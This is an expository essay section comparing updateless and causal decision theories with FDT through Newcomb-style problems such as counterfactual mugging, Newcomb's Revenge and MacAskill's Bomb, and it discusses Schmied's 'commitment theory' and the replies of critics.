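MacDermott and colleagues show that a CDT agent who wants to act as she would have committed herself to act has to change her theory in two ways. They use *mechanised* causal graphs, which pair each ordinary variable with a second variable that determines how the first behaves. For a decision D, the second variable is the agent's decision rule R, which maps each thing she might observe to what she would do. A competent predictor responds to R, so the graph has an arrow to the prediction from R but none from D.

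In this notation, a CDT agent chooses the act with the highest value of:

E[U | do(D = d), observations]

E[U | …] is the utility she expects given whatever follows the bar, and "do" again means setting a variable by hand. To act as she would have committed herself to act, she needs this instead:

E[U | do(R = r)]

She now chooses a rule instead of a single act, and she no longer takes her observations as given when she compares the rules.

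The transparent boxes show why she needs both changes. Suppose she sees the million and makes only the first change, so that she compares rules but takes the full box as given. The rule of leaving the $1,000 gets her $1,000,000, and the rule of taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000, so she takes both. Now suppose she makes only the second change. She sets aside what she has seen and gives the box a probability *p* of being full, but she still chooses a single act:

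Leaving the $1,000: $1,000,000 × p

Taking both: $1,000,000 × p + $1,000

She again takes both boxes. If she makes both changes, the rule of leaving the $1,000 when the million is there is worth $990,010, and the rule of taking both boxes is worth $11,000. These are the values she would have given to being bound and being free, respectively. In the opaque version, she hasn't observed anything that matters, so the first change is enough.

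MacDermott and colleagues use this to sort decision theories in two ways. A theory can be *updateful*, taking observations as given, or updateless. It can also be evidential, causal or functional, where a functional theory's graph has arrows for logical dependence as well as physical causes.

| Theory | Opaque boxes | Transparent boxes, million visible | Dilemma with an identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|
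| EDT | Takes one | Takes both | Cooperates |
| CDT | Takes both | Takes both | Defects |
| Updateful FDT | Takes one | Takes both | Cooperates |
| Updateless EDT | Takes one | Takes one | Cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | Takes one | Takes one | Defects |
| FDT | Takes one | Takes one | Cooperates |

An updateless CDT agent leaves the $1,000 in the transparent boxes without using logical arrows, so an FDT agent's willingness to act on commitments she never made comes from being updateless. She does need the logical arrows for the twin, because the twin's decision rule isn't a physical effect of hers.

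Updateless CDT also avoids FDT's unsolved problem of finding the logical arrows, because it needs only ordinary causal knowledge. In principle, researchers could get this knowledge by randomly assigning decision rules to people like the agent and seeing how they do when they meet the predictor. Updateless EDT needs even less, since researchers could simply observe such people without assigning them rules. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only in problems that philosophers consider badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

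### Counterfactual mugging

With the transparent boxes, an agent who follows the updateless rule nearly always ends up with a million dollars. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, the rule may require her to pay when she can no longer gain anything from following it. In Carlsmith's version, a predictor called Omega picks a distant digit of π without knowing whether it is odd or even. Omega promises to ask the agent for $1,000 if the digit is odd. If it is even, Omega will predict whether she would have paid had it been odd, and will give her $1,000,000 if it predicts that she would have. The digit turns out to be odd, and Omega asks for the money.

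CDT and EDT agents refuse. The digit is settled, no million is coming, and paying would only make them $1,000 poorer. But before anyone had worked out the digit, they would have thought it equally likely to be odd or even. If Omega's predictions are right 99% of the time:

Policy of paying: 0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $494,500

Policy of refusing: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $5,000

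If Omega has not yet made its prediction, all three theories allow an agent to bind herself to pay. A CDT agent would spend up to $489,500 on a device that made her pay.

An updateless agent pays Omega even if she has never bound herself to do so. This is harder to accept than leaving $1,000 in a box, because she knows when Omega asks for the money that she is on the losing side of the bargain. Carlsmith uses a digit of π instead of a coin. The digit could never have been even, so she can't easily console herself with the thought that another version of her, in some other branch of the universe, got the million.

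Whether an FDT agent pays depends on how she uses the digit. If she treats it as an observation, like seeing a full box, she ignores it when comparing policies, so she pays. If the beliefs she uses to compare policies already include the digit, then no policy would win her a million dollars, so she refuses.

### Which earlier state of knowledge to consult

To act as she would have committed herself to act, an agent has to imagine some state of knowledge from which to make the commitment. In counterfactual mugging, she gets different answers from different states. Let *r* be the probability of an even digit in the state she consults. Then:

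Advantage of paying = $980,000 × r − $1,000 × (1 − r)

Paying is the better policy if *r* is more than 1 in 981. It is therefore better if she imagines knowing about the offer but nothing about the digit, and worse if she imagines that she has already worked out the digit and is 99.99% sure it is odd.

She could also go back further, to a time before she had heard of Omega. She might then think it just as likely that she would meet a contrary predictor who never asks for anything, but who gives $1,000,000, if the digit is even, to people it expects to *refuse* Omega. If this predictor is as reliable as Omega, the two prizes cancel out and only the risk of losing $1,000 is left:

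| State of knowledge she consults | Advantage of a policy of paying Omega |
|---|---|
| Knows about the offer but nothing about the digit | $489,500 |
| Knows about the offer and is 99.99% sure the digit is odd | −$902 |
| Has heard of neither predictor and thinks them equally likely | −$250 |

Carlsmith raises this difficulty for every theory of this kind. He asks how far back an agent should go, whether to her childhood or to before she was born. Going back to her childhood might mean accepting the commitments of an ignorant child who perhaps believed in a religion she has since rejected. A superintelligent version of the child would know more, but would also have to forget some things, such as what is in the boxes, and it isn't clear which things. There may also be no real moment to go back to. If the agent learned the digit at school and heard about Omega's offer yesterday, there was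 never a time when she knew about the offer but not the digit.

Meacham saw part of this problem in 2010. He thought that using an agent's actual first beliefs would be arbitrary, and preferred to use what she ought to believe if she had no evidence. He credits Dennis Whitcomb with another suggestion, which is to use the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation. Both ideas avoid the problem of the foolish child, but the agent must still work out what someone with no evidence should think about Omega and its rivals. Carlsmith doubts that anyone could tell which policy such a starting point supports.

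The person who commits herself at twenty uses the beliefs she has on that day, so nobody needs to ask which of her earlier selves should have decided.

### Predictors that reward two-boxers

The agent does have to estimate which predictors she will meet. Schwarz shows why with a problem called *Newcomb's Revenge*. The two boxes look the same as in the original Newcomb's problem, with $1,000 in the transparent one, but a demon has tried to predict what she would do in that original problem. It put a million dollars in the opaque box if it expected her to two-box there, and left the box empty if it expected her to one-box.

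Everyone, including FDT agents, should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, because one-boxing here gains nothing. If the demon predicts correctly, those who take both boxes leave with $1,001,000 if they would two-box in Newcomb's problem and $1,000 if they would one-box in it.

Suppose that an agent will meet one of these predictors, that each is right 99% of the time, and that *n* is the probability that hers is Newcomb's. A commitment to one-box in Newcomb's problem gains a CDT agent $979,000 if she meets that predictor and loses her $980,000 if she meets the demon:

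Value of the commitment = $979,000 × n − $980,000 × (1 − n)

This is positive only if *n* is above about 50.03%. Schwarz thinks the demon is no more far-fetched than Newcomb's predictor, and concludes that without more information about the world we can't say which disposition is better.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered a case like this in their paper on FDT. They grant that a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and that a similar problem could be built against any theory. They make their claim for FDT only about what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. By this standard Newcomb's problem is fair, but Newcomb's Revenge isn't, because the demon rewards the agent for what she would do with different boxes.

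Schwarz doesn't see why one problem is less fair than the other, since in both a predictor favours people with a particular disposition. The problems do differ, because a person can win the million in Newcomb's problem by being someone who one-boxes in it, while no way of behaving in Newcomb's Revenge wins it. But a two-boxer will say that by the time she reaches the boxes, nothing she does can win the million in either problem. The definition of fairness therefore appeals mainly to people who already think that the prediction of a choice depends on that choice.

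Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. They imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on behaviour, so the game counts as fair by their definition, but the FDT agent always loses and other agents may win. They think the proper comparison is with a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself, but they have no general method for matching up such games.

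One of Schwarz's readers made the more practical reply that demons like this are rare. Hardly anyone sets out to reward people for being untrustworthy. But people decide all the time whether to trust someone with money or power based on what they think of her character, and these decisions have the structure of Newcomb's problem. Schwarz answered that decisions with this structure may be less common than they look, because real people also care about integrity, their reputation and one another. If someone keeps her word because she values keeping it, CDT may already recommend that she do so.

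The reader's reply is a good reason to make a general commitment, because anyone deciding whether to make one has to consider how common fair and unfair predictors are. It gives less support to the view that one-boxing is right whatever the world is like. If demons were common, an updateless agent who took them into account would choose to be a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem too.

### Commitment as loyalty to an earlier self

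In a later essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied tries to keep FDT's advice without its account of rational choice. The essay addresses a dispute between academic philosophers and users of LessWrong, an online forum where FDT has many supporters. Schmied suggests that FDT's supporters have been studying what people should commit themselves to, rather than rational choice.

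The essay starts from an ordinary case of blackmail, in which everyone agrees that the agent should have committed to refusing. Schmied proposes that she now make a "great commitment" to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. If she is later in the city with the driver who rescued her from the desert, she will pay him. She may still think paying is irrational, but she does it out of loyalty to her earlier self, who made the commitment, much as someone gets up early because she told herself to the night before.

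Schmied calls it tautological that people should make the great commitment. This is true for predictions that the commitment can influence. But the commitment also covers predictors that have already finished examining the agent. A CDT agent would leave those predictors out, as son of CDT does.

Schmied answers that humans barely face this problem, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough for it to matter. An old predictor would have had to know a person well enough to tell whether she would later make the great commitment or adopt FDT itself, even though both would lead her to act in almost the same way. If there are no such predictors, a CDT agent loses nothing by including them in the commitment, so she has no reason to leave them out.

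The argument is plausible for people, whose minds nobody can yet copy or scan in that much detail. It is weaker for a computer program, because somebody may have kept its original code, as the blackmailer does in Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail case. Schmied thinks nearly all agents will be in the same position as humans when they make the commitment, but whether they are depends on who had access to them beforehand.

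Another limit of the great commitment, which one of Schmied's readers pointed out, is that it seems to make people updateless only about things they learn after making it. Someone who already knew the digit of π when she committed had no reason, by her own standards at the time, to promise Omega $1,000. A fully updateless agent would pay anyway. The content of the commitment is also vague, as Schmied accepts. On this view, the technical work on updateless theories is an attempt to spell out what people have committed to. Agents who commit before they have spelled it out may bind themselves to something foolish, as agents in a commitment race may.

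### Bomb

William MacAskill devised a problem called Bomb that tests both proposals severely. In Schmied's retelling, the agent is the last person in the universe and must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover her living room in glitter that takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box is either empty or holds a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Omega, long dead, predicted what she would do on seeing a bomb in the left-hand box. It put a bomb there if it expected her to take the right-hand box, and nothing if it expected her to take the left-hand one. Omega makes a mistake in this situation once in a trillion trillion times. The agent sees a bomb in the left-hand box.

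To compare the policies, suppose she would pay $100 to avoid the cleaning and counts her death as a loss of $10,000,000. A trillion trillion is 10²⁴, so before the prediction the expected costs were:

Policy of going left: $10,000,000 ÷ 10²⁴ = $10⁻¹⁷

Policy of going right: about $100

Going left is the better policy unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as cleaning up glitter. Before the prediction, all three theories would therefore let her bind herself to go left. Once they see the bomb, CDT and EDT agents go right, while agents who follow FDT or cohesive decision theory go left and burn to death. According to Schmied, MacAskill regards this as a decisive objection to FDT, and Schwarz has called FDT's advice "insane".

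Suppose first that the agent did bind herself, with a machine that now pushes her hand to the left. She dies because of extraordinarily bad luck, like someone who chooses a very safe airline and dies in a crash. No theory implies that she rationally chose to die, because she made no choice after seeing the bomb.

If she has only made the great commitment, she can still reach for the glitter. Schmied imagines her trying to, finding that she can't betray her past self, and going left in tears. Whether anyone could be that loyal is, for Schmied, an empirical question about psychology. The sight of the bomb suggests that she couldn't. Suppose she had been 99.9999% sure that she would keep the commitment. Omega almost never puts a bomb in front of someone who would go left, and almost always puts one in front of someone who would go right. The odds that she is about to break her commitment are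 therefore:

0.000001 ÷ 10⁻²⁴ = 10¹⁸, or a billion billion to one

One reader wrote a different ending for Schmied's story along these lines, in which the agent decides that Omega must have known her better than she knew herself, goes right, and spends a week picking glitter out of the carpet.

The arithmetic explains why almost nobody will ever die in this way. It doesn't determine what the agent should do, because she could still go left and prove Omega wrong. In practice, she should suspect that somebody has lied to her about the error rate. Schmied agrees that a real person in this position should question all her assumptions, but the problem stipulates that she doesn't.

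Now suppose that she never committed herself to anything. The great commitment then gives her no reason to go left, because she has no earlier promise to keep. She should still go left according to FDT and cohesive decision theory. Some of FDT's supporters argue that her decision also settles what happens in the vast number of cases where Omega predicts correctly, and that going left saves her the cleaning in those cases. Critics reply that she can see the bomb and has no reason to believe those other cases exist.

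Carlsmith gives an example closer to real life. A woman has a button that will destroy the world. Aliens want to conquer it intact, and they will stay away if they predict that she would press the button during an invasion. She would rather be enslaved than dead, but would much rather be free. The aliens predict that she won't press it, and they invade. Committing herself to press the button may have been worth it beforehand, if the aliens were unlikely to misjudge her, but now that they have come, pressing it can no longer keep them away. Carlsmith points out that people who control nuclear weapons are in much the same position.

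### Whether to call it rational

Schmied's readers disagreed about whether to separate good commitments from rational choices. One reply, apparently from the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, supports the separation, arguing that CDT is right about which acts are rational and FDT is right about which decision procedures are rational. Newcomb's problem shows that a rational procedure may not produce rational acts, though people expect it to. Utilitarians have a similar disagreement about whether to judge single acts or general rules by their results.

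Schmied holds that people should force their future selves to be irrational. Wei Dai objected that this gives up the word "rational" too easily. Dai thinks it makes no sense to concede this before ruling out a simpler account, on which people should always do what is rational. He cares more about getting the concept right than about making FDT's advice easier to accept. He says a compromise might win over more people at first but leave everyone more confused in the long run.

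Schmied replied that rationality could have two sides, one for choices and one for commitments, and that theorists already sort their theories in two ways, as MacDermott and colleagues do. Schmied doesn't regard commitment theory as the final truth either. The essay recommends it to academic philosophers as a way to accept most of FDT's advice, and says FDT's supporters are closer to being right.

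For someone who has made the general commitment and can keep it, the dispute is mostly about words. But someone who sees the bomb and has never committed to anything still has to choose a box. If rationality means following the policy that looked best before the prediction, she should take the left box and die. If that policy binds her only if she actually committed to it, she should take the right box, which leaves her with only glitter to clean up.
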